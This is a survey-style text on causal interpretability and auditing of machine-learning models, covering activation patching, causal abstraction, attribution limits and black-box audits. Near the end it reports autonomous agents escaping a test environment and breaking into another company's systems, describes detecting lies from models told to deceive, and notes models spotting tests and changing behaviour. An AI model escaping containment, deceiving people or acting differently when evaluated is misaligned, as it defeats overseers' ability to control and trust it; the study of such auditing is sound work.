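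Even with better data, the method assumes faithfulness, as Cheng and colleagues did. This assumption rules out independence by coincidence. Suppose effusion raises a network's pneumonia score but also blurs the image, and the blurring lowers the score by the same amount. If blur is not among the concepts, effusion and the score are independent, and FCI deletes the connection between them although effusion affects the score in two ways. Exact cancellation may be rare, but in a small sample FCI cannot distinguish it from near-cancellation.

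Small samples also cause errors, even without any cancellation, because FCI treats a failure to detect an association as independence. An attribute without an edge may be irrelevant to the model or just rare in the data. The problem gets worse as FCI accounts for more attributes at once. Four attributes with five values each have 625 combinations, so the 3,538 bird images provide an average of fewer than six per combination. For this reason, Sani and colleagues merged attributes and never accounted for more than four at a time. One wrong test can also affect other conclusions. In the simulation, the result for rectangles would change if FCI wrongly connected horizontal bars to the prediction.

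### Observation or editing

An edge in such a graph doesn't show the size or direction of an effect. To estimate these from observed texts, analysts have to adjust for everything else in the text that might affect the prediction. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) points out that a more detailed description of the rest of the text captures more confounders, but leaves fewer texts containing the concept that have a comparable counterpart without it. Matching has the same difficulty, as with the restaurant reviews, where good matches were scarce.

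If the analyst can query the model, a good edit is better evidence than either. Comparing the predictions for a letter and its polite version requires neither faithfulness nor a large sample, and it measures the size of the effect. The editor is still a source of uncertainty, but the analyst can check the edit by reading both letters, which is easier than checking for a hidden confounder in old records. Sani and colleagues accept that simulated interventions may be more informative than observation, and suggest testing their own graphs by realistically adding effusion to X-rays and seeing whether the prediction changes.

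Observation is the only option when an analyst has a log of predictions but cannot submit new inputs, or when no editor can make the change convincingly. It can also reveal that the list of concepts is incomplete, as the double-headed arrow did when circles were missing. An analyst who edits only the shapes on the list would correctly find that rectangles have no effect, but would have no evidence that circles do.

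Someone still has to list the concepts. Sani and colleagues tried algorithms that extract concepts from images, but none suited their purpose. One approach finds the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction. It returns another image, and a person then has to work out whether the altered pixels correspond to a wing, a shadow or no nameable concept.

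## Interventions inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers set by training, can look for politeness inside the network instead of rewriting letters. To score a letter, a neural network computes thousands or millions of intermediate values, called activations. That person can record any of these values, overwrite some partway through a run, and let the network finish the calculation.

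### Every step known, none of them meaningful

A network's calculation is already a structural causal model. Each activation has an equation that produces it from earlier activations, such as

h_3 ← max(0, 0.8·h_1 − 1.2·h_2 + 0.1)

The trained model's computation graph has an arrow from each activation to the ones computed from it. Overwriting an activation h_3 with a constant c is exactly the intervention do(h_3 = c). Karimi distinguishes the causal model given by this graph from the causal model of the world.

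Knowing every equation in a network may not be enough to understand it. The equation for h_3 fully explains how it gets its value, but h_1 and h_2 may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Tull and colleagues point out that a network's formal structure doesn't supply such meanings, so any interpretation has to be added to it. A single neuron often has no single meaning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several, possibly unrelated, concepts. It defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

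Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare large networks to the weather or an economy, where many small-scale variables interact and people reason with a few large-scale ones instead. Unlike in those systems, researchers can measure and set every small-scale variable in a network exactly, so the difficulty is finding the right large-scale variables and checking that they accurately describe what the small-scale ones do.

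### Switching a component off

The simplest internal experiment is ablation, which resembles the study of brain lesions. The researcher picks a component, such as a neuron or an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between words), replaces its output with something uninformative, and sees what changes.

The measured effect of a component depends on what replaces its output. Suppose one component of the bank's network outputs 11 for polite letters and 9 for rude ones, and the network adds this output to the score. The two kinds of letter are equally common. Setting the output to zero lowers polite letters' scores by 11 points and rude letters' by 9, mostly because it removes a constant 10 that doesn't depend on politeness. Setting it to its mean of 10 lowers polite letters' scores by one point and raises rude letters' by one, so it removes only the part that depends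 on politeness.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours replacing an activation with its mean or with its value on another input, because both methods delete information that varies across a dataset and preserve what is constant. Zero is an arbitrary value, and zeros or random noise can push the network far from its usual states. The choice of dataset also matters. If the bank computed the mean from polite letters only, the mean would be 11, and replacing the component's activation with it would have no effect on any polite letter.

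Ablation can show that a component matters but not how the network uses it. It can also miss components that have a backup. If two components both signal politeness and the next step needs only one of them, switching off only one doesn't change the output.

### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching uses two inputs that differ in one respect, for example a polite and a rude version of the same letter:

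1. Run the network on both letters and record the activations.
2. Run it on one of them again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value from the other letter's run.
3. Compare the new output with the two original outputs.

Suppose the polite letter scores 64 and the rude one 60. If copying one activation from the polite run into the rude run raises the score to 63, that component can transmit three of the four points. Copying in the opposite direction need not give the same answer. Here is what happens when two components signal politeness and the investigator patches only one:

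| What the next step requires | Polite activation copied into the rude run | Rude activation copied into the polite run |
|---|---|---|
| A signal from either component | 64 (full effect) | 64 (no effect) |
| Signals from both components | 60 (no effect) | 60 (full effect) |

Copying a component's activation from the polite run into the rude run tests whether the component is sufficient to raise the score, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to keep the score high. An investigator who tried only one direction could wrongly conclude that an important component does nothing.

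Patching traces only what differs between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt. Patching between these prompts can reveal components that respond differently to the two people, but not those that detect a political leader, since their activations would be the same in both runs.

Results also depend on how the output is measured. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends using the difference between the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the right and wrong answers. Measuring only the probability of the right answer may miss components that make that answer less likely. The same paper warns that corrupting an input with random noise, which the model was not trained on, could produce illusory results.

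### Direct and indirect effects

A drug may affect a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the components of GPT-2 as mediators between the model's input and output, as aspirin is between the drug and the disease.

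One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. To find out how much of this change passes through a particular component, the investigator sets the word and the component's activation separately:

| Effect | Word in the prompt | Component's activation taken from |
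|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | nurse | the "nurse" run |
| Total | man | the "man" run |
| Direct | man | the "nurse" run |
| Indirect | nurse | the "man" run |

Vig and colleagues express each effect as a proportional change from the baseline, so the total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Suppose that an input x changes from 0 to 1, that a component m copies x, and that the output is 2x + 3m + 4xm. The total effect is 9, the direct effect (x = 1, m = 0) is 2, and the indirect effect (x = 0, m = 1) is 3. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction term 4xm, which is zero unless both x and m change. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues instead start from the changed run and undo one change at a time, which gives a direct effect of 9 − 3 = 6 and an indirect effect of 9 − 2 = 7. Both effects then include the 4, so anyone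 comparing studies has to check which definition each study uses. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects did add up to approximately the total, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

The total effect is meant to measure gender bias, but for the nurse prompt it also includes a reasonable response to the word "man". If GPT-2 had assigned "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", the ratio would have been 1 and the total effect would still have been 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1.

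Another of their datasets avoids this problem. One prompt reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the two continuations are "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing "she" to "he" should make no difference to a model without stereotypes about nurses and farmers. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, patching ten attention heads changed the relative probability of the continuations as much as patching all 144. The first six heads selected were in the model's fourth and fifth layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so they would normally have cancelled out part of the change produced by the ten.

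### Does the network follow a given algorithm?

Patching shows where information travels. To claim that a network follows a particular algorithm, one needs a correspondence between the two, and causal abstraction makes this precise. The investigator assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and a rule that translates the group's values into values of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm,

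τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

Here L_i is the state of the network after the intervention, τ translates network states into algorithm states, ω translates interventions, and H_ω(i) is the state of the algorithm after the translated intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. Activations that correspond to nothing in the algorithm are left out.

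Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a model implements a hypothesized algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the operation as running the model on one input, the base, with some variables set to the values they would have had on another input, the source. This is activation patching in which the algorithm specifies what the output should be.

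*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates interchange interventions with a network that computes a + b + c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, stores it at some location, and then adds c. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Setting S to 9 in the algorithm's base run gives 9 + 3 = 12. To test the hypothesis, the investigator copies the activations at the supposed location from the network's source run into its base run and checks whether the network outputs 12.

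One such success is weak evidence, because each number in this source exceeds its counterpart in the base by 3. Any location that holds two of the three numbers would also give 12. A source with unequal differences, such as (2, 5, 8), separates the possibilities:

| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
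| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 9 |
| c | 9 | 11 |
| a + b | 12 | 10 |
| a + c | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 14 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |

Even if a location passes the tests on every pair, it might hold a and b separately rather than their sum, since copying both numbers also copies their sum. To find out whether the network has added them, the investigator can try to swap a while leaving b in place.

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For inputs of three digits, each from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. If the outputs agree for 700,000 pairs, the accuracy is 70%. A swap that shouldn't change the answer counts as agreement even at a location the network never uses. On a balanced true-or-false task, such swaps can bring the accuracy to about 50%.

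A common alternative is a probe, a small model trained to read a variable such as S from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues object that a probe can find information that the network contains but never uses. They applied interchange interventions to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The sentences had several quantifiers, as in "every baker eats no bread". The BERT model, which answered 88% of the hardest test questions correctly, partly followed the logical steps used to generate the dataset, but a simpler network, which answered 46% correctly, did not.

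The variable may not have neurons of its own. Suppose two neurons store s + t and s − t. If s = 3 and t = 1 in the base, their values are 4 and 2, and if s = 9 and t = 5 in the source, their values are 14 and 4. Replacing the base's s with the source's while keeping t at 1 requires the values 10 and 8, which swapping individual neurons can't produce. The investigator has to convert the two neurons into s and t, swap s, and convert back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a conversion. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation of the activations until swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects the algorithm predicts.

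### One network, several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to find out how GPT-2 small adds three numbers. At each of the 12 layers, they tested seven hypotheses about what the layer holds: one of the three numbers, the sum of one of the three pairs, or the total. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately with high accuracy, so the network had not yet added them. At layer 11, they could swap only the total. In between, the pair hypotheses were partly accurate, and the one for the first two numbers was the most accurate. This is probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes the second number it has access to the first but not the third.

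The total passed every test at every layer, even before the model had added anything, for the same reason that numbers pass the test for S before they are added. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial hypothesis because it makes no claim about intermediate steps.

An accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be right for most inputs or misleading for all of them. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different algorithms describe different inputs. For example, the network might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and the last two when it is larger. Their procedure assigns each algorithm as many inputs as it can describe at a chosen level of accuracy, and leaves the rest to the trivial hypothesis. Coverage is the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm describes.

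There is a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Assigning every input to the trivial hypothesis gives perfect accuracy but no coverage, while applying one algorithm to every input gives full coverage but more errors. Combining algorithms improves this trade-off. In layer 7 of the arithmetic network, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms at accuracies of 90% and above. In a second task, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate 64 logical formulas of the form "not (not X and Y)". At perfect accuracy, no single algorithm covered more than half of the formulas, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At 80% accuracy, each algorithm alone covered all of them.

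These gains come partly from the extra freedom, because the procedure groups inputs by which algorithm fits them. It also tests each algorithm only on swaps between inputs in its own group, so a good score doesn't show that the network itself sorts inputs into these groups.

The same kind of search works on larger models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of DAS to a 7-billion-parameter language model, about 60 times the size of GPT-2 small. But finding an algorithm in a network is informative only if the search could have failed.

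### Maps that do the computing themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a search with no limit on the complexity of the conversion can hardly fail. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer preserves enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some possible state leads to each output.
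- The network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task passes the interchange intervention test for being an abstraction of the network. In the addition example, if a layer still holds a, b and c separately, a sufficiently flexible conversion can compute S itself by adding a and b. After the swap, it has to return a state from which the rest of the network will output 12, and such a state exists by the third assumption. The network then appears to store S, although the conversion computed it.

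Experiments suggest that such conversions can be learned in practice. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The supposed algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other. With flexible conversions, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. On a simpler task, accuracy on untrained networks was more than 80%.

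They also found a partial reply. When they allowed only linear conversions, such as rotations, accuracy on a model with 410 million parameters approached 100% only after full training. A rotation can separate mixed variables but can't carry out an algorithm, so its success is stronger evidence about the network than the success of an unrestricted conversion. But there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear search would miss those. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer a theory that leaves the form of the conversion open and treats each proposed conversion as a hypothesis to test.

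Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the conversion should be. A useful safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the conversion succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Several explanations can remain possible even when a network computes a simple function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

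Researchers found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, or 45,543 in total. The researchers then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms could be matched to the network in ways that passed every interchange test, with 159 such matches in total.

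As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates did not noticeably reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the calculation.

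Some of this ambiguity arises because the tests are weak. XOR has only four possible inputs, and many gates behave identically on them. For example, a network can compute XOR by combining "a and not b" with "b and not a". These are never both true, so no input can distinguish whether the final gate is OR or XOR, but an intervention that makes both true can. Also, a circuit that works alone is not necessarily the one the full network relies on. If two circuits each work alone, the correct explanation may be that the network has a backup. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would account for the whole network and justify leaving a component out. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

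They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make identical predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may likewise be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible. This is reasonable as long as the explanations give the same predictions for the interventions the engineer plans to make. Two circuits in different places can both predict every answer of the intact network but predict different results when someone deletes a neuron. The network's response to a particular swap is the same whichever algorithm one uses to explain it, so the results of individual experiments are not ambiguous.

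Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and real language models might be less ambiguous. They reply that anyone who believes this has to show why the problem would disappear at scale.

### States the network never enters

Patching can combine two normal halves into a state that never occurs, much like the impossible inputs in attribution. Grant and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable when one swaps individual neurons. Suppose two neurons' values always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and one input gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's value from the second input produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, the same happens for any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

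This matters if later parts of the network respond to the difference. For example, a neuron might switch on only when the two values add up to more than 1.5. Within the circle, the sum never exceeds about 1.41, so the neuron is always off in normal use. In the patched state the sum is 2, and the neuron switches on. If it then produces the output the investigator predicted, the experiment confirms a mechanism through a route that the network never normally uses. The neuron could also change the output for untested inputs.

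A deviation can also be harmless, for instance if the later layers multiply it by zero. Grant and colleagues stress that whether it is harmless depends on the claim being made. A deviation that never reaches the output can't undermine a claim about the output, but it might undermine one about an intermediate layer.

One study found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), all moved activations away from their natural distribution. It notes that this doesn't by itself make the methods' conclusions wrong. In an earlier dispute over whether DAS can activate routes that are dormant when the network runs normally, its defenders replied that the explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the network. That is a good defence of DAS as a means of control, but a weaker defence of the claim that it reveals how the network normally works.

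In an ordinary layered network, copying a whole layer's activations from the source run would avoid unnatural combinations, but it would only reproduce the source run's output and reveal nothing about the layer's parts. Grant and colleagues instead add a penalty to distributed alignment search (DAS) that keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the deviation from natural states without lowering accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a modified version also improved the results of interventions unlike those used to train DAS's conversion of activations. Grant and colleagues describe the method as an initial step.

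*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, also flags suspicious patches. It records each component's usual activations and measures how far a patched activation lies from their average, taking their spread and correlations into account. Beyond a distance of 2, it labels the patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. These labels are only a rough guide, because an unusual state can have a large effect through the network's normal route, and a patch with a small effect on one prompt may have a larger one on another. Unless the distance is rescaled, a limit of 2 would also flag almost every natural state of a component with 64 roughly Gaussian activations, since their typical distance is about √64 = 8.

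## What queries to an opaque model cannot establish

Most people who want an explanation of a model can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot overwrite its activations. Even if the four premises behind explaining a model by experiment all hold and every answer is genuine, each answer is a fact about the model in only one case.

### More cases than anyone can test

A form with ten yes-or-no questions can be completed in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, so 1,024 queries reveal the whole function. With 300 questions there are 2^300 possible forms, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

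If the function could be anything, querying 1,023 of the short form's 1,024 possible sets of answers still doesn't determine the last score. Analysts use fewer queries by assuming something about the cases they haven't tested. For example, if each answer adds a fixed number of points whatever the other answers are, the analyst can work out every score from eleven queries, one with all ten answers set to no and ten that each change a different answer to yes. If answers can also interact in pairs, the analyst needs one more query per pair.

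| Assumption | Queries for 10 questions | Queries for 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | about 2 × 10^90 |
| Answers interact at most in pairs | 56 | 45,151 |
| Each answer has a fixed effect | 11 | 301 |

The 11 queries in the last row cannot confirm the assumption behind them, because some set of fixed effects fits any 11 such scores. The analyst can test it on random forms. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of random queries m needed to come across a behaviour that occurs in a fraction ε of cases, with probability at least 1 − η:

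m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

It takes 300 random queries to have a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that affects one case in 100, and about three million to find one that affects one case in a million. If the model's outputs match the analyst's formula on 300 random forms, the formula is probably right for at least 99% of forms, but it could still be badly wrong for a few.

That percentage applies only to the kind of cases the analyst sampled. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers tested on very few snowy roads and that someone then drives in a snowy region. For an evaluator who only samples test cases, the average error in the estimated risk is, in the worst case, at least

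(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where ε is the frequency of snow in the tests, δ is its frequency in use, and L, between 0 and 1, is how much worse the car does in snow. If snow appears in one test in 10,000 but on 80% of the owner's trips, and L is 1, the error after 1,000 tests is at least 18 percentage points.

An investigator who can choose the inputs can avoid this problem by submitting pictures of snow, but only if she thinks to try them. Choosing inputs helps much less when the problem cases follow no guessable pattern. Srivastava proves that if these cases are scattered at random, m queries find one with probability at most mε, even if the investigator uses every answer to choose the next query.

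The evidence an audit needs depends on what it is supposed to show. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a study of language models that may leak secrets, distinguishes three goals. A single query can find one leak, and random sampling can estimate a limit on the share of records that leak. Certifying a limit for every permitted prompt requires checking each one or giving a proof that covers them all.

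Real models are often regular enough for queries to reveal a great deal. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on 25 clinical variables from a stroke trial to predict death or dependency. They planted a flaw in 24 of the 32 models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, wrote simplified copies that accounted for 97.6% of the variation in their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, and the three misses all involved the smallest reversal. But the prompt had named the three kinds of flaw, and every flaw changed the predictions for at least 1% of patients, so the audits are weak evidence that queries would find rare or unexpected flaws.

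GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% of those failed a test of the model's average behaviour. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships between patients' features and their risk. A faithful description of a model includes the noise it has learned, and only 11% of these relationships held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features.

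### The impossibility theorems for feature attribution

Attribution methods summarise many queries in one number per feature, which can discard information someone needs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one.

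Suppose two models score applicants by income alone. Our applicant earns 40 (in thousands), and in the baseline half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 60.

| Income | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 35 | 45 | 55 |
| 40 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 |

Both models give her 50 and have a baseline average of 45, so any complete method attributes +5 to her income in both. But a higher income would raise her score in model A and lower it in model B, and she cannot tell from the attribution which model she faces.

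Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any way a prediction might respond to a feature near the applicant's value, and for any number, some model responds in that way and gives the feature that number as its attribution. Two models can therefore give a feature the same attribution but respond to it differently near that value. The proof assumes that the feature is continuous, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the applicant's value, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

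Suppose someone uses only the attribution to judge whether the prediction rises or falls with income. The main theorem is that her worst-case chance of recognising a rising model and her worst-case chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, a total she could match by tossing a coin.

A worst-case result might not matter for models that people train in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested whether attributions could be used to infer whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as taking its gradient, sometimes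 did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

Attributions can be calculated correctly and still fail in these ways. In the example, the applicant's score is 5 above the baseline average, so +5 is correct. The mistake is to use it to judge whether a higher income would help.

The theorem does not apply if we answer that question by querying the model directly. A single query with an income of 41 returns a score of 51 from model A and 49 from model B. This works because the query tests the model near the applicant's income, whereas the attribution also depends on the scores of people who earn 20 or 60.

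Questions about a whole range of values need an additional assumption, because an output could spike between any two tested values. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether any change of up to δ in a feature moves the output by at least ε, and assumes that the output changes by at most L per unit. A spike of height ε then has a base at least 2ε/L wide, unless its peak is at the edge of the range. By the formula of Bilodeau and colleagues, n random queries detect the sensitivity with probability

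1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries have a 92% chance of at least one success. If ten features can vary together, reaching a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so coverage is again a problem.

### The same function, computed differently

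Suppose the bank's form accepts at most five late payments. One program calculates the score as 73 − 8 × (late payments). Another looks it up in a table with the entries 73, 65, 57, 49, 41 and 33. Both programs give the same score for every input the form accepts, so comparing scores cannot reveal which one the bank uses. Input effects, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations are also the same for both, because they depend only on the function from inputs to outputs.

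The applicant has no reason to care which mechanism the model uses, since two fewer late payments would get her 57 either way. A court doesn't need to know the mechanism either if it only wants to know whether changing the gender on a form changes the decision.

The mechanism matters when someone modifies the program. Replacing the 8 with a 6 changes every score except that of a perfect record, while editing one entry in the table changes only one score. The mechanism also matters if the bank starts accepting forms with six late payments, for which the formula gives 25 and the table has no entry. In practice, investigators have tested only some of the possible inputs, and knowing that a program uses a formula would be good evidence about its outputs on the rest. But if two models agree on every possible input, they will behave the same in any new situation until someone changes one of them.

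He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how much an experiment can reveal about mechanism. Their measure, D*, is the information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the closest one that would make a claim about it false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to establish a true claim, and asserts a false one with a probability of at most α, needs on average at least

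ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is about 300.

In one example, two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, have the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay therefore cannot distinguish the networks, and D* is zero. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

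Trained networks differ in similar ways. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, to report whether it contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were always right. The smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they could intervene on internal states and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. (Such a certificate doesn't imply that the circuit is unique.)

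### What outside auditors can reach

People outside the company that runs a model rarely have the ideal conditions assumed so far. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third parties can often only send queries and read outputs, and developers decide whether to allow even that. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are becoming more restrictive as competition grows.

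*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists what an investigator who sees only inputs and outputs lacks: the system prompt, retrieved documents, logs, and records of tool use. If a chatbot refuses a request, the investigator cannot tell whether the trained model or a hidden instruction caused the refusal. The formula of Datta and colleagues requires 18,445 queries for a pass rate. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, that would take 19 days, and the company may update the model in that time.

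Outside investigators can have poor access to a model even after a serious incident. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe such a case in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

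Goyal, Cen and Ho also compared how much different kinds of access help an auditor. In one experiment, the auditor estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor's own model was large enough to use the extra queries. Seeing the classifier's internal activations reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor who can query freely needs little else to estimate it.

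Goyal, Cen and Ho trained detectors to identify lies in replies from four language models that had sometimes been instructed to deceive. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors trained on 3,000 conversations without internal activations averaged 0.90. Adding activations from one layer raised the average to 0.98, and with those activations, detectors trained on only 100 conversations averaged 0.92. Internal access helped most with the kinds of lies that were in the training data. On other kinds, the average fell to 0.67 even with full access.

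All these estimates assume that the model's answers are genuine and that it behaves as it does in ordinary use. Operators can make explanations misleading by controlling what outsiders see. Recent models often identify queries as possible tests, so a query that looks like a test may change the model's behaviour.

### Replacing the black box

Most of these difficulties would disappear if people could read the model. The rule list that Rudin compares with COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A reader can use these three rules to answer any what-if question about the model, including questions about untested cases.

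Rudin, who wants interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, argues that they are often as accurate as black boxes when the data consist of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked for black boxes with explanations, an interpretable model performed just as well. Rudin suggests that this is because a finite dataset usually allows many different models of similar accuracy, and a large and varied set of models probably includes a simple one.

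She also objects to how people use black boxes. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries, and if clerks get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges may not realise that they have to take it into account themselves. Heat maps meant to explain a network show which parts of an image it relies on but not how it uses them, and they can look almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

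Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, that companies may earn less from them, and that a ban applied too broadly could deter useful products.

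Recent work partly supports her on accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network for tabular data that matched black boxes on two datasets and fell slightly short of the best ones on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and confirmed a drawback she mentions, that methods explicitly aiming for simple models take much longer to train. *Transparent AI* (2025) cautions that the accuracy gap may be larger for high-dimensional data and subtle patterns. The bank might therefore replace its scoring model with a short list of rules, but struggle to replace the language model that reads applicants' letters.

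Philosophers have challenged her demand for faithful explanations. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* defends putting intelligibility before completeness as broadly the right approach. But *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, computing explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is intractable.

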